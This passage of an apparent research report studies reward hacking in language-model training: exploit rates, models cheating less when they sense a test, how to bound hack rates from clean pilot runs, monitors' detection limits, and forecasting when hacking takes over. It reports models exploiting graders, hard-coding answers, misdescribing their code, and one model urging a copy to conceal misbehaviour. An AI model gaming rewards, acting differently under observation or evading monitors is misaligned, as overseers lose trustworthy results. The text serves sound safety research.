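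Smaller tests can understate hacking even when they show the right trend. Thaman also built a set of small tasks, such as checking dates or counting functions, and recommends them for early experiments and smaller models. When chained together, the small tasks showed the same pattern as the full ones. But in chains of five, the average exploit rate was 2.3 percent on the small tasks and 8.1 percent on the full ones.

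The length of the session matters too. Roth and colleagues had models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier games. Three models hacked in this setting, and they often played several games, winning some and losing some, before they found the file that contained the answer. After a first hack they almost always hacked again. A test that wiped the memory after each game would have missed much of this hacking.

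### A low rate for one exploit says little about another

Even on tasks of similar difficulty, a model that ignores one exploit may readily use a different one. The games in the study by Roth and colleagues contained four planted exploits: a file with the solution, a bug in the game's code, a file with the opponent's instructions, and a file that let the player insert text into what the opponent reads. These are the hack rates for four of the models:

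| Model | Read the solution | Used the bug | Read the opponent's instructions | Inserted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% | 5.7% |

Of the 12 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the bug least but inserted text for its opponent far more than any other. Across all 12, the correlation between reading the solution and using the bug is almost zero. If a pilot only tests whether a model reads the solution, a developer can't use the hack rate to predict whether the model will use the bug.

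GPT-5.4 had the lowest average hack rate in these games, yet it cheated in a different setting. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK AI Security Institute asked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic to break into simulated computer systems. The rules were clear, and each task had an intended solution. All five models tried shortcuts, workarounds or actions that the rules prohibited. The two companies at the top of the tracker therefore don't produce models that are honest in every setting.

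### When the model recognizes a test

A model may also cheat less because it recognizes that someone is measuring its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a November 2026 test of two Anthropic models in a *honeypot*, an environment that contains a deliberately tempting shortcut. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

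| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less than the older one, and much less still when the prompt mentioned measurement. Someone who saw only the 7 percent figure would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

The evidence is thin. It comes from one added sentence in one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The original title called the model paranoid and was changed because a commenter objected. The added sentence may have worked partly as a hint to behave well. In Roth and colleagues' puzzle experiments, telling a model to follow the rules reduced hacking in all five models, and forbidding hacking outright reduced it further but didn't eliminate it.

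peralice found a second reason to be careful with low rates. On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of rollouts, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, although the two models tie on Gray Swan's tracker. Some of the flagged rollouts looked like false alarms at first, because Fable 5.2's account of its solution was innocent. A closer look showed that the account gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the difference mattered to what the code did. In an ordinary programming task with a weak grader, the model cheated as well. A reviewer who skims the policy's own summaries at the end of a pilot could make the same mistake.

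Anthropic's audits suggest that its newer models more often recognise that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the company's finding that in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked its recognition of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changes as a result, or in which direction. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer visible faults, because they may have learned to evade detection. OpenAI shared incidents with METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

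For a developer running a pilot, the main danger is in the separate tests given to a policy after training. The pilot and the target run are both training runs with similar tasks and the same verifier, so a policy has no obvious reason to treat them differently. It may behave differently in a honeypot test at the end of the pilot, so a low cheating rate there is weak evidence about what the policy does while it is earning reward.

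### How far the objection succeeds

The objection is enough to reject any simple rule that more capable models hack more. Comparisons that varied only model size and kept the reward fixed had already given mixed results, and the tracker shows that a developer can release a very capable model that seldom cheats on ordinary tasks. A low rate of cheating should also help in later training, because a model that rarely tries to hack produces fewer exploits for training to reinforce.

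A clean pilot is reassuring only if the reward has no flaws that the target policy would learn to exploit, and a finished model's good behaviour doesn't show that. The model's low rate of cheating may even result from large-scale checking, such as Anthropic's repair of its training environments in spring 2026. Nobody has measured how much those repairs contributed to the low rates of the company's later models, but they are a poor argument for relying on small pilots instead.

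A low initial hacking rate also doesn't prevent a model from learning to hack when the reward is flawed. The Qwen3-4B model that Wong and colleagues trained started with a hacking rate of 0.09 percent, including failed attempts, and ended up hacking in most of its answers. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate on the tracker is almost nine times that starting rate, though it was measured on quite different tasks.

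## What can a clean pilot run certify?

One hack in a pilot run proves that the reward has a flaw, but a clean pilot proves much less. Skalse and colleagues showed that almost every useful proxy is hackable for some pair of policies, and a pilot covers only the policies along its own training path. A clean pilot can therefore put an upper bound on how often particular policies hack on particular tasks, but it can't certify the reward itself.

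### Zero hacks in 20,000 rollouts

Doctors have the same problem with a procedure that has not yet harmed anyone. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a hospital that moves low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks to beds without heart monitors. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has had a cardiac arrest. The risk is evidently low, but 100 patients are too few to show that it is zero.

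Suppose each rollout has the same probability $r$ of containing a hack, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ rollouts contain none is $(1-r)^n$. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of $r$ at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-r)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 cases. For the hospital's 100 patients, the upper limit is 3 percent.

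If a pilot finds no hacks in 20,000 rollouts, the 95% upper limit on the hack rate is about 1.5 in 10,000. At that rate, a target run of 20 million rollouts would contain about 3,000 hacks, even if training did not make them more common. To bring the expected number at the upper limit below one, the developer would need more than 60 million clean pilot rollouts, three times as many as in the target run.

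### One policy and one set of tasks

The limit applies to the policy that produced the rollouts, and in a pilot the policy changes at every step. At 768 rollouts per step, 20,000 rollouts come from 26 successive policies, and the limit applies to their average hack rate. The last policy is the most relevant to a longer run, but it produced only 768 rollouts, so the limit on its own hack rate is about 0.4 percent. A developer can get a tighter limit for the final checkpoint by freezing it and sampling another 20,000 rollouts without any training, though that limit would not apply to the policy one update later.

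The limit is also an average over tasks. A rate of 1.5 in 10,000 could mean that the policy hacks in 15 percent of its attempts at one task in every 1,000 and never on the others. If the target run contains a larger share of tasks like that one, the overall rate rises even though the policy has not changed. Dropping every task on which all attempts pass or all fail, as Xiaomi does, could also raise the rate by increasing that share.

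### Rollouts in the same run are not independent

Suppose the 20,000 rollouts consist of 16 attempts at each of 1,250 problems. If a few problems have a loophole and the policy always uses it, the 16 attempts at a problem count as one observation. The clean pilot then gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,250 on the share of such problems, or 0.24 percent, 16 times the figure from the simple calculation.

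Training also links rollouts on different problems, because an update on one problem changes the policy's behaviour on the others. Deng and colleagues estimated how strongly a hack on each programming problem raises hacking on the others. The most influential hack was on a grid-colouring problem, where the policy hard-coded answers for three grid sizes and returned 0 for everything else. Whether such a rollout appears early in a run is partly luck, but it affects all the later rollouts. This helps explain why the onset of hacking varied substantially between runs of the same recipe.

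A developer who wants to know whether a *run* will hack therefore has to count runs. The formula is the same, but with so few observations the 3/n shortcut doesn't work, so these limits come from the exact equation:

| Clean runs with different seeds | 95% upper limit on the share of runs that hack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

A single clean pilot rules out very little on this measure, however many rollouts it contains. Wong and colleagues had only three clean runs when they first judged their screening safeguard successful, and that result is compatible with hacking in up to 63 percent of runs.

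*EvalSafetyGap* asks anyone who reports a hack rate to state the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs and the rule for what counts as an exploit. It also asks them to say whether the policy could inspect the tests and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

### Hacks that the detector misses

So far the calculation has assumed that someone would recognize every hack. If the detector catches only a share $s$ of them, a clean result limits the rate of *detected* hacks to $3/n$, and so limits the true rate to

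$$\frac{3}{s\,n}.$$

If a detector catches only half of all hacks, the upper limit on the hack rate after 20,000 rollouts with no detected hacks doubles to 3 in 10,000. If it catches a tenth, the limit rises to 15 in 10,000.

This correction assumes that the detector misses hacks at random, but detectors tend to miss particular kinds. A detector might catch nearly every edited test file but miss every solution copied from a cache. Then $s$ is zero for copied solutions, and no number of clean rollouts can put an upper bound on how often they occur.

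### A limit that extends into training

Everything above concerns policies that have already produced rollouts, but one mathematical guarantee covers a policy that training has not reached yet. It uses that policy's KL divergence from the initial policy, which is measured in *nats* when the logarithm is natural.

Let $p$ be the probability that a rollout from the initial policy contains a given exploit, and let $q$ be the probability after training. Let $K$ be the KL divergence between the two policies over whole rollouts. Now sort all rollouts into just two groups, those with the exploit and those without. Sorting throws information away, so it can only make the two policies harder to tell apart, and the KL divergence between the sorted outcomes is at most $K$:

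$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\le K .$$

Separating the logarithms gives

$$q\ln\frac1p+(1-q)\ln\frac1{1-p}+\big[q\ln q+(1-q)\ln(1-q)\big]\le K .$$

The second term is never negative, so dropping it keeps the inequality true. The bracket is lowest when $q$ is one half, where it equals $-\ln 2$. Putting in that lowest value and solving for $q$ gives

$$q\le\frac{K+\ln 2}{\ln(1/p)} .$$

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) derive the bound this way in *Fano's inequality for random variables*. They also prove that it holds for averages, so a developer can use the average $p$ and average $K$ over many prompts.

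Suppose the initial policy uses an exploit once in 10,000 rollouts, so that $\ln(1/p)$ is 9.21. If training moves the policy by 1 nat, the exploit can appear in at most 18 percent of rollouts. At 5 nats the limit is 62 percent. Above about 8.5 nats the limit exceeds 100 percent and is useless. This is close to the true threshold of 9.21 nats, the distance at which a policy can exploit every time by reproducing only the initial policy's exploiting rollouts.

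A developer seldom knows $p$, but can combine this bound with the rule of three. If 20,000 independent rollouts from the initial policy contain no exploit, $p$ is probably below 1.5 in 10,000, and after 1 nat of training the exploit can appear in at most 19 percent of rollouts. A hundred times as many clean rollouts would lower that figure only to 13 percent, because the bound depends on the logarithm of $p$. Getting it down to 10 percent would take about 68 million. (Estimating rates too small to observe requires something other than counting.)

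The result does not transfer to a larger model, because the larger model has its own $p$. Suppose it initially uses the exploit in 1 percent of rollouts, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the pilot model. After one nat of training, the bound would allow the exploit in up to 37 percent of rollouts, and at 3.9 nats it would reach 100 percent and rule nothing out. To apply the bound to the target run, the developer has to sample from the target's own initial policy.

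*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a related bound that does not require knowing $p$. If the error in the proxy always lies within an interval of width $M$, the average gap between proxy and true reward can change by at most $M\sqrt{K/2}$. For a pass-or-fail verifier whose only mistakes are false passes, $M$ is 1 and the average gap is the share of false passes. The bound covers every exploit at once, including unknown ones, but it is loose, as the paper acknowledges. It allows the share of false passes to grow by up to 10 percentage points when $K$ is 0.02 nats, and by up to 71 points when $K$ is 1 nat.

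### Real training soon exceeds the limit

A few nats is very little for a long rollout, because the divergence adds up over every token. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a final drift of 0.082 nats per token for a model trained on preference comparisons, and calls it mild. At that rate, an answer of about 104 tokens would use up the 8.5 nats. The comparison is rough because the paper measured the drift on reference answers instead of the trained model's own. To stay within the 8.5 nats, a coding rollout of 130,000 tokens, like those in Xiaomi's run, would need a drift below 0.00007 nats per token.

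Total KL divergence also grows quickly with training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. At that rate, if a policy moves 1 nat in its first 100 steps, the limit for the 1-in-10,000 exploit rises from 18 percent at step 100 to 51 percent at step 200, and is useless before step 300. Other settings matter too. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), sampling 16 attempts per maths problem instead of 2 more than doubled a model's measured KL divergence, so a pilot that samples fewer attempts to save money may also move the policy less.

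Exceeding the limit doesn't mean hacking will occur. For example, picking the best of 1,000 answers moves the policy by about 6 nats, and the formula allows a hacking rate of up to 72 percent at that distance. But the procedure can pick the exploit only if at least one of the 1,000 answers contains it, which happens 9.5 percent of the time when $p$ is 1 in 10,000.

Developers can limit the drift with a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from a reference policy. However, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) notes that several recent recipes drop the penalty. Its own recipe keeps it but periodically replaces the reference with a newer version of the policy, because the penalty otherwise comes to dominate training. Once the reference is replaced, the penalty no longer measures the distance from the initial policy.

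Distances between successive reference policies don't simply add up. If an exploit again starts at 1 in 10,000, a single budget of 2 nats, measured from the initial policy, keeps it below 28 percent by the exact inequality. Two stages of 1 nat, with the reference reset in between, allow up to 16 percent after the first stage and 79 percent after the second. The policy can then be 6.8 nats from the initial one.

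Even a firm limit may allow bad behaviour. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to play a teacher chatting with a student, rewarding it for how positive the student's replies sounded. The language model Mixtral served as both the student and the initial policy. An ordinary penalty didn't work well because it no longer restrained the policy once the policy had found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, so they built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

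With a total divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to reply with nothing, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently. The first few empty messages used most of the budget, because after them the initial policy would have predicted more silence anyway. A language model that compared the transcripts preferred the original teacher to the trained one 89 percent of the time at 20 nats and 85 percent at 10. Lengthening the conversation under the same total budget lowers the divergence per token, but it did not make empty messages less frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence.

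They also doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. A model that imitates people can still be more likely than people to produce such behaviour, particularly when the behaviour is simple. The $p$ in the bound is the model's probability of the behaviour, so a developer can't assume it is tiny because no human would do it.

### Making a clean result mean more

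The pilot should include several seeds, for the reasons in the table of clean runs, and several model sizes, because hacking can rise or fall with size. It should also continue well past the point where scores level off. In the puzzle experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, cheating began as the true reward plateaued in two of the models that hacked, and as it dropped in two others. A developer who ended training when the true reward stopped improving would have stopped just as the cheating started.

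A pilot should include both hard and easy tasks. Hard tasks are needed because honest attempts at them are less able to compete with an exploit. If the target run orders its tasks from easy to hard, a pilot that copies the first part of the run will include only easy ones. Deng and colleagues found that hacking took over earlier when easy tasks came first than under many other orderings, possibly because the hard tasks, where correct answers are rare, were then grouped together late in training. Easy tasks are needed too, because harder tasks can also reduce hacking. When Khalifa and colleagues tested their trained models on two sets of programming problems, all of the models hacked less on the harder set, perhaps because the hacks themselves were harder to carry out.

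The pilot also needs a measure of true reward that isn't used in training. Deng and colleagues judged solutions with a full suite of tests, often dozens per problem. They also checked any test function that the policy wrote for itself, and called it harmful if it passed a placeholder that only returns 0, rejected the reference solution, or tested less than the full suite. They counted a rollout with a harmful test function as a hack even if its code was correct or the attempt failed, so a count of zero is stronger evidence than it would be if they had counted only successful hacks.

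False passes that look like honest mistakes also deserve attention, because they show that a wrong program can earn full reward. In a second environment, the policy could see a few example tests and earn full reward by passing only those. Most early false passes were ordinary wrong programs and few were clear hardcoding, but hardcoding eventually dominated.

Anthropic similarly keeps its independent measure separate. According to its April 2026 risk report, the company does not train against its monitors or alignment audits or use them to tune a fix. When they expose a problem, it builds a separate small test for developing the fix and draws the new training data from a third source. A developer who patches a reward until the pilot's own detector stops flagging problems loses this separation, and the last pilot is then clean partly because the developer kept changing the reward until it was.

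### Planting exploits on purpose

A developer can check whether a pilot would have detected an exploit by planting a known one, called a *positive control*. Chemists do the same when they run a test on a sample that they know contains the substance they are testing for. Without a control, a clean pilot could mean either that the reward is sound or that the detector misses exploits.

The simplest kind of check tests only the detector. In Anthropic's April 2026 check, its training monitor caught about 90 percent of known reward hacks. It missed one in which the model tried to use a tool in an unsupported way, because it classed this as inefficient rather than as an attempted hack. It missed another because the prompt described the hack as permissible.

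Anthropic then made the controls harder by having Claude Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught, to make them less detectable. When the model had one attempt per hack, detection rates fell by 1 to 60 percent, but every hack would still have counted as a severe issue. When it had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40 percent of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because Anthropic doesn't train against the monitor, so the policy gets no such feedback. Together, the results show roughly where the detector stops working, which a single detection rate would not.

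A detection rate is also less certain when it is based on few hacks. Catching 18 out of 20 gives a rate of 90 percent, but that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. Anthropic's 90 percent is a share of *known* hacks, so it can't be used as $s$ for kinds of hacks that nobody has described yet.

A detector test starts from finished transcripts, so it can't show whether the pilot's policy would ever have found the exploit. For that, the developer has to plant flaws in the environment and train on it. The flaws should range from easy to hard, for example:

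1. The verifier passes an empty answer.
2. The policy can edit the test file.
3. A file containing the answer lies among many decoys.
4. The same file is encrypted, and the key is in another folder.

Suppose the policy learns to exploit the first two flaws in all five seeds, the third in one seed and the fourth in none. A clean pilot on the real reward, with the same model and run length, is then good evidence that the reward has no flaws about as easy to exploit as the first two. It is weak evidence against flaws like the third and almost none against flaws like the fourth. If the policy doesn't learn even to give the empty answer, the pilot was too weak for a clean result to be informative.

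These controls need separate runs, and the developer should discard the policies afterwards. Deng and colleagues found that hacks on one problem can spread to others, so a control inside the real pilot could create the behaviour it was meant to detect. Each run should contain only one planted flaw, because a policy that already earns full reward with an empty answer can't earn more by finding the encrypted file. The flaws should differ in kind as well as difficulty, because in the games that Roth and colleagues built, a model's use of one exploit barely predicted its use of another.

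### Claims a clean pilot supports

The table assumes independent pilot rollouts and a detector that catches every hack, except where noted in a row. The limits are at 95 percent confidence.

| What the developer did | Supported claim | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Found no hacks in 20,000 rollouts from one frozen checkpoint | This policy hacks in fewer than 1.5 in 10,000 rollouts on this mix of tasks | The policy will hack as rarely after more training, or on other tasks |
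| Did the same with a detector that catches half of all hacks, whatever their kind | The rate is below 3 in 10,000 | Hacks of a kind the detector never catches are rare |
| Found no hacks in ten full pilot runs with different seeds | Fewer than 26% of runs with this model, recipe and length will hack | A longer run, or one with a larger model, will stay clean |
| Found no exploit in 20,000 rollouts from the target's initial policy, and kept total KL within 1 nat | The exploit will appear in at most 19% of rollouts | The exploit will stay rare after 9 nats, or in a model with a different starting rate |
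| Saw proxy and independent measure rise together for the whole pilot | The reward was useful over that stretch of training | The two will keep rising together |
| Saw the pilot find easy planted flaws but miss hard ones | Similar easy flaws are probably absent from the real reward | Hard flaws are absent |
| Found no hacks in any pilot | The policies tested did not visibly exploit the reward | The reward is unhackable |

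## Can smaller runs predict when a known exploit will take over?

In one test, small runs predicted the timing well. Deng and colleagues built a simulator called SimHack, fitted it to ten runs of a small model, and predicted when hacking would take over in a model almost seven times as large, with an average error of about 11 percent. This is an easier problem than interpreting a pilot run that shows no hacking, because the developer has already seen the exploit in the small runs and wants to know how long training can continue before it takes over.

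Fixing a known flaw isn't always practical, because complex environments are hard to secure completely and penalizing hacks during training can teach a policy to hide them. If some loopholes will remain, a developer can still look for a training *recipe* under which hacking takes over late. A recipe is the initial policy, the tasks and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per task. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks.

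### How the simulator works

SimHack replaces the policy with a table that holds three probabilities for each task: a correct solution, a hack, and anything else. A forecast takes five steps:

1. Sample the target's initial policy many times on every task, and record how often each kind of behaviour occurs.
2. Pick the tasks that the recipe would train on next, and draw outcomes at random from their current probabilities. A task with 20 percent correct, 1 percent hacks and 79 percent other might yield 3 correct solutions, no hacks and 13 others in 16 draws.
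3. Score each outcome against the others on the same task, as GRPO does.
4. Update the probabilities for every task, including those outside the batch.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the end of the run and note the onset. Then simulate the whole run again with new random draws.

One hundred simulated runs give a distribution of onsets. The update in step 4 has the form

$$S_{t+1}\propto\alpha(B_t)\odot S_t+\beta(B_t),$$

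where $S_t$ is the table of probabilities, $B_t$ is the batch of outcomes, and $\odot$ multiplies the tables entry by entry. The multiplicative term $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and the additive term $\beta$ introduces new ones.

The actual program works with logarithms. For each task and behaviour it stores $\Delta$, the amount by which training has changed the log of that behaviour's probability relative to "other". Leaving out a smoothing step, the update is

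$$\Delta_{t+1}=(1+\eta m_t)\,\Delta_t+\eta u_t,$$

where $m_t$ is the multiplicative term, $u_t$ is the additive one and $\eta$ follows the learning rate. Because $\Delta$ starts at zero, the multiplicative term has nothing to act on at first, and only the additive term can set hacking in motion.

If training has brought $\Delta$ to 0.5 for correct solutions and 2 for hacks on the task that started with 20 percent correct solutions and 1 percent hacks, the task now has 27.6 percent correct solutions and 6.2 percent hacks. If the next batch then gives hacking a multiplicative term of 0.1 and an additive term of 0.3 (with $\eta=1$), the $\Delta$ for hacks rises to 2.5 and their share to 9.8 percent. This can happen even if the batch contained no rollout on this task, because hacks on other tasks contribute to both terms.

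Deng and colleagues chose the terms that best reproduced, step by step, the behaviour in the small model's runs. They gave each task two short lists of numbers, one for how strongly its outcomes influence other tasks and one for how strongly it responds to theirs. With 992 tasks, a separate number for each task's effect on every other would have meant almost a million numbers for each kind of behaviour. The rules for how hacking grows and spreads come from the small model, and the starting probabilities from the target model.

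### The test on a larger model

For the reference runs, Qwen3-0.6B was trained on programming problems in a single random order. The loophole, taken from *Steering RL Training*, lets the policy define the function that tests its code. The simulator then forecast the onset for the larger Qwen3-4B under eight recipes that differed in task order, learning rate or the number of rollouts per task. To check the forecasts, Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B ten times under each recipe.

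They compared the simulator with a compute-intensive alternative: running the target recipe five times and assuming that further runs will behave the same way. For each recipe, they used five of the ten real runs to predict the other five, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

| Measure | Five real runs | SimHack |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 23.5% | 11.3% |
| Penalty for misjudging the early onsets (lower is better) | 0.083 | 0.079 |
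| Rank correlation between predicted and actual onset | 0.67 | 0.85 |

A simulation based on a smaller model can predict onset better than real runs of the larger one. This is probably because onset varies so much between seeds that the median of five real runs is a noisy estimate, whereas the simulator can average over 100 runs. With many more real runs, the estimate would presumably be better than SimHack's.

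Under the recipe with the lower learning rate, both methods had zero error, probably because hacking never reached half of the rollouts. When that happens, the researchers record the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the error is 12.9 percent for SimHack and 26.9 percent for the five real runs, so SimHack is still more accurate.

Changing other settings along with model size did not obviously hurt the forecasts. The error was 13.8 percent for a recipe that changed only the model and kept the small runs' task order and settings. It was 8.5 percent with 64 rollouts per task instead of 16.

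The second row of the table matters most to a developer who plans a single expensive run. By the median onset, the exploit would have taken over half of such runs, so that step is too late to be a safe stopping point. Deng and colleagues therefore also forecast the step by which the exploit would have taken over a fifth of runs, and penalized overestimates four times as heavily as underestimates. On this forecast, SimHack was only slightly better than five real runs on average, and it was worse for three of the eight recipes.

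The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and one run of the larger model took about 49. Testing eight recipes five times each on the larger model would therefore take about 1,960 GPU-hours. This comparison leaves out the initial sampling of 1,024 rollouts on each of 992 tasks. That is about a million rollouts, roughly 20 times as many as in an average training run in the study. Sampling takes less compute than training, and a developer needs to do it only once for each initial policy, so SimHack saves the most compute when there are many recipes to compare.

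### Why a higher starting rate can mean a later takeover

A simpler forecast, based only on how often each initial policy hacks, can get the order of takeover wrong. Deng and colleagues found that one policy hacked more often than another before training, yet hacking took substantially longer to dominate it. The starting rate also can't explain why hacking set in at very different times in runs that shared an initial policy but used different training recipes.

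Jessica Li's experiments at Prime Intellect seem to point the other way, because the secretly rewarded words took over in order of how common they were at the start. Above a starting rate of about 1 percent, each doubling saved 3 to 5 steps. In that comparison, though, only the word changed. Li also did the reverse, keeping the secret word ("silver") and changing how the model could earn reward honestly. The model had to write short texts under constraints, such as using no commas, and its reward was

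$$R=(1-w)\,V+w\,H,$$

where $V$ is the score for meeting the constraints, $H$ is 1 if the text contains the secret word and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the weight of the secret reward. If $w$ were 0.2, adding the word would pay whenever it lowered $V$ by less than 0.25.

| How the model earned $V$ | What happened to $V$ | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| By meeting every constraint at once | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
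| By meeting the easiest constraint | Was 1 from the start | 47 |
| By meeting any one constraint | Was 1 from the start | 51 |
| By partial credit for all constraints | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| By partial credit for seven constraints | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The prompts were identical, so "silver" was equally rare at the start of each run, yet the slowest takeover took twice as long as the fastest. The word spread soonest when the model couldn't improve its honest score, either because the task was too hard or because it already had the maximum score. The starting rate is therefore a reasonable guide to takeover time only when the honest alternatives are similar. Even in the idealized case where log-odds grow at a constant rate, an exploit that starts at 1 percent of rollouts and grows by 0.03 per step reaches half of them at step 153, while one that starts at 0.1 percent and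 grows by 0.08 per step reaches half at step 86.

Li also found that in every run where the model hacked, the variance of the secret reward across rollouts peaked within two steps of the takeover. The variance of a binary outcome with probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. The peak therefore coincides with the takeover and gives no advance warning of it.

### Choosing a task order that delays hacking

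Task order is easy to change, so Deng and colleagues used a simulator, SimHack, to optimize it. They designed a set of orderings by hand, used SimHack to pick the four most promising, and then trained the larger model on them. Onset came 96.6 percent later on average than with four simpler orderings: random, easiest first, most hackable first and most hackable last. The model also solved 4.7 percent more problems honestly before onset. Across all eight orderings, the rank correlation between simulated and actual onset was 0.79.

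It's hard to tell how much of the result came from SimHack's selection and how much from the candidates' designs, because the researchers had designed the candidates to delay hacking and did not train on the ones that SimHack rejected.

Delaying hacking also doesn't prevent it from taking over later. If hacking would have taken over at step 100, a delay of 96.6 percent moves that to about step 197. This is enough for a developer who can stop training before then, but it would make little difference in a run of 7,400 steps like the longest one by Khatri and colleagues.

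### A forecast from payoffs

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) forecast the outcome of training from the reward for each answer. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a short Python function has a bug. If it answers "correct", it earns $b$ without any check. If it answers "buggy", it earns $r$ only if it supplies an input on which the function fails. The exploit, which they call a bluff, is to answer "correct" when the function has a bug.

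Let $p$ be the probability that the model's input works, $r$ the reward for an honest attempt that works, and $b$ the reward for a bluff. An honest attempt earns $pr$ on average, so training should favor honesty if $pr/b$ is greater than 1. For the 3-billion-parameter coding model, $p$ was 0.735 before training, so $r$ had to be at least 1.36 times $b$.

This simple rule ignores the functions that have no bug. For those, training correctly reinforces the answer "correct", and the habit carries over to the buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, an update makes the model more honest exactly when

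$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}>1+\kappa .$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate weighted towards the functions on which the model still gives both answers, and $\kappa$ measures the push from the bug-free functions relative to the push from the buggy ones. Practice raises $\tilde p$, while $\kappa$ falls as the model becomes consistent on the bug-free functions. The model can therefore return to honesty even if bluffing earns more reward at first, provided that its attempts improve before bluffs replace them (the "race" in the title).

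They tested the simple rule in seven settings: four with logic puzzles, two with coding models, and one with maths problems where the model could answer "I don't know". No run with $pr/b$ above 1 collapsed, which they defined as giving at most 20 percent honest answers. In six settings they found one ratio at which every run collapsed and another at which every run stayed honest. The threshold lies between the two. That range included 1 in four settings and was entirely below 1 in the other two. For both coding models the range was wide, from 0.95 to 2, with a single run at each end.

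To show that improvement in honest attempts can keep the exploit from taking over, they also ran a "lottery" that rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's starting success rate. Both rewards have the same expected value at the start, so an audit of average reward on the initial policy could not distinguish them. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the real checker became much less honest and then recovered, ending between 68 and 85 percent honest, while all four lottery runs collapsed.

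They also recorded a forecast before running a harder set of puzzles at a ratio of 0.92. They gave each run with the real checker a 4 to 13 percent chance of recovering, and none of the three did. At those odds, all three would fail 66 to 88 percent of the time, so this part of the forecast was easy to get right. Their forecast that these runs would still be more honest than the lottery runs was more informative. The real-checker runs ended 20 to 47 percent honest, compared with at most 0.2 percent for the lottery runs.

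### What an early reading can get wrong

A short pilot could have misjudged many of these runs in either direction. Just above the threshold, honesty on the puzzles fell from 99 percent to between 84 and 94 percent, then recovered to between 94 and 98 percent. On the code task, honesty in runs at a ratio of 1.25 fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. A developer who stopped during the dip would have rejected a reward under which honesty later rose again.

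Near the threshold, the outcome also depends on chance. Two runs at a ratio of 0.93 looked alike for the first 30 steps, but only the one that initially fell further ended up honest. In Bottman and Oblomkov's model, a run at that ratio has a 15 to 59 percent chance of recovering. In such cases, the best forecast is a probability, and more measurements from the same early steps won't give a definite takeover time.

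The same rewards can also have opposite effects on models with different abilities. When the honest answer earned 1.39 times as much reward as the bluff, a model with a success rate of 0.66 failed to stay honest in all three runs. After extra training that rewarded only answers the checker could confirm, the same model had a success rate of 0.77 and stayed honest in all three, though the extra training had probably lowered $\kappa$ too. So a small model could bluff under a reward where a larger, more accurate model would stay honest. To avoid mispredicting the larger model's behavior, a developer can measure $p$ on that model's own initial policy, which requires sampling but no training.

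Rewarding the honest answer far more than the bluff causes a different problem, which is that the coding models start reporting bugs in sound functions. From measurements taken before training, Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that this would happen when the reward for the honest answer was more than about 2.2 times the reward for the bluff. At a ratio of 2, both models recognized sound functions about as well as before training. At 3, they called about half of them buggy.

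### Explaining the growth as well as fitting it

SimHack's fitted numbers describe how fast hacking grew in the reference runs but not why, so it is hard to know whether they will hold elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures behind a change in how often a model shows a trait. The paper reports that the framework held up across several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. It is meant to help developers find and remove the pressure that makes a bad trait spread. Developers could also use this kind of measurement to check a forecast, by testing whether the pressures in a small run are still present in the large one.

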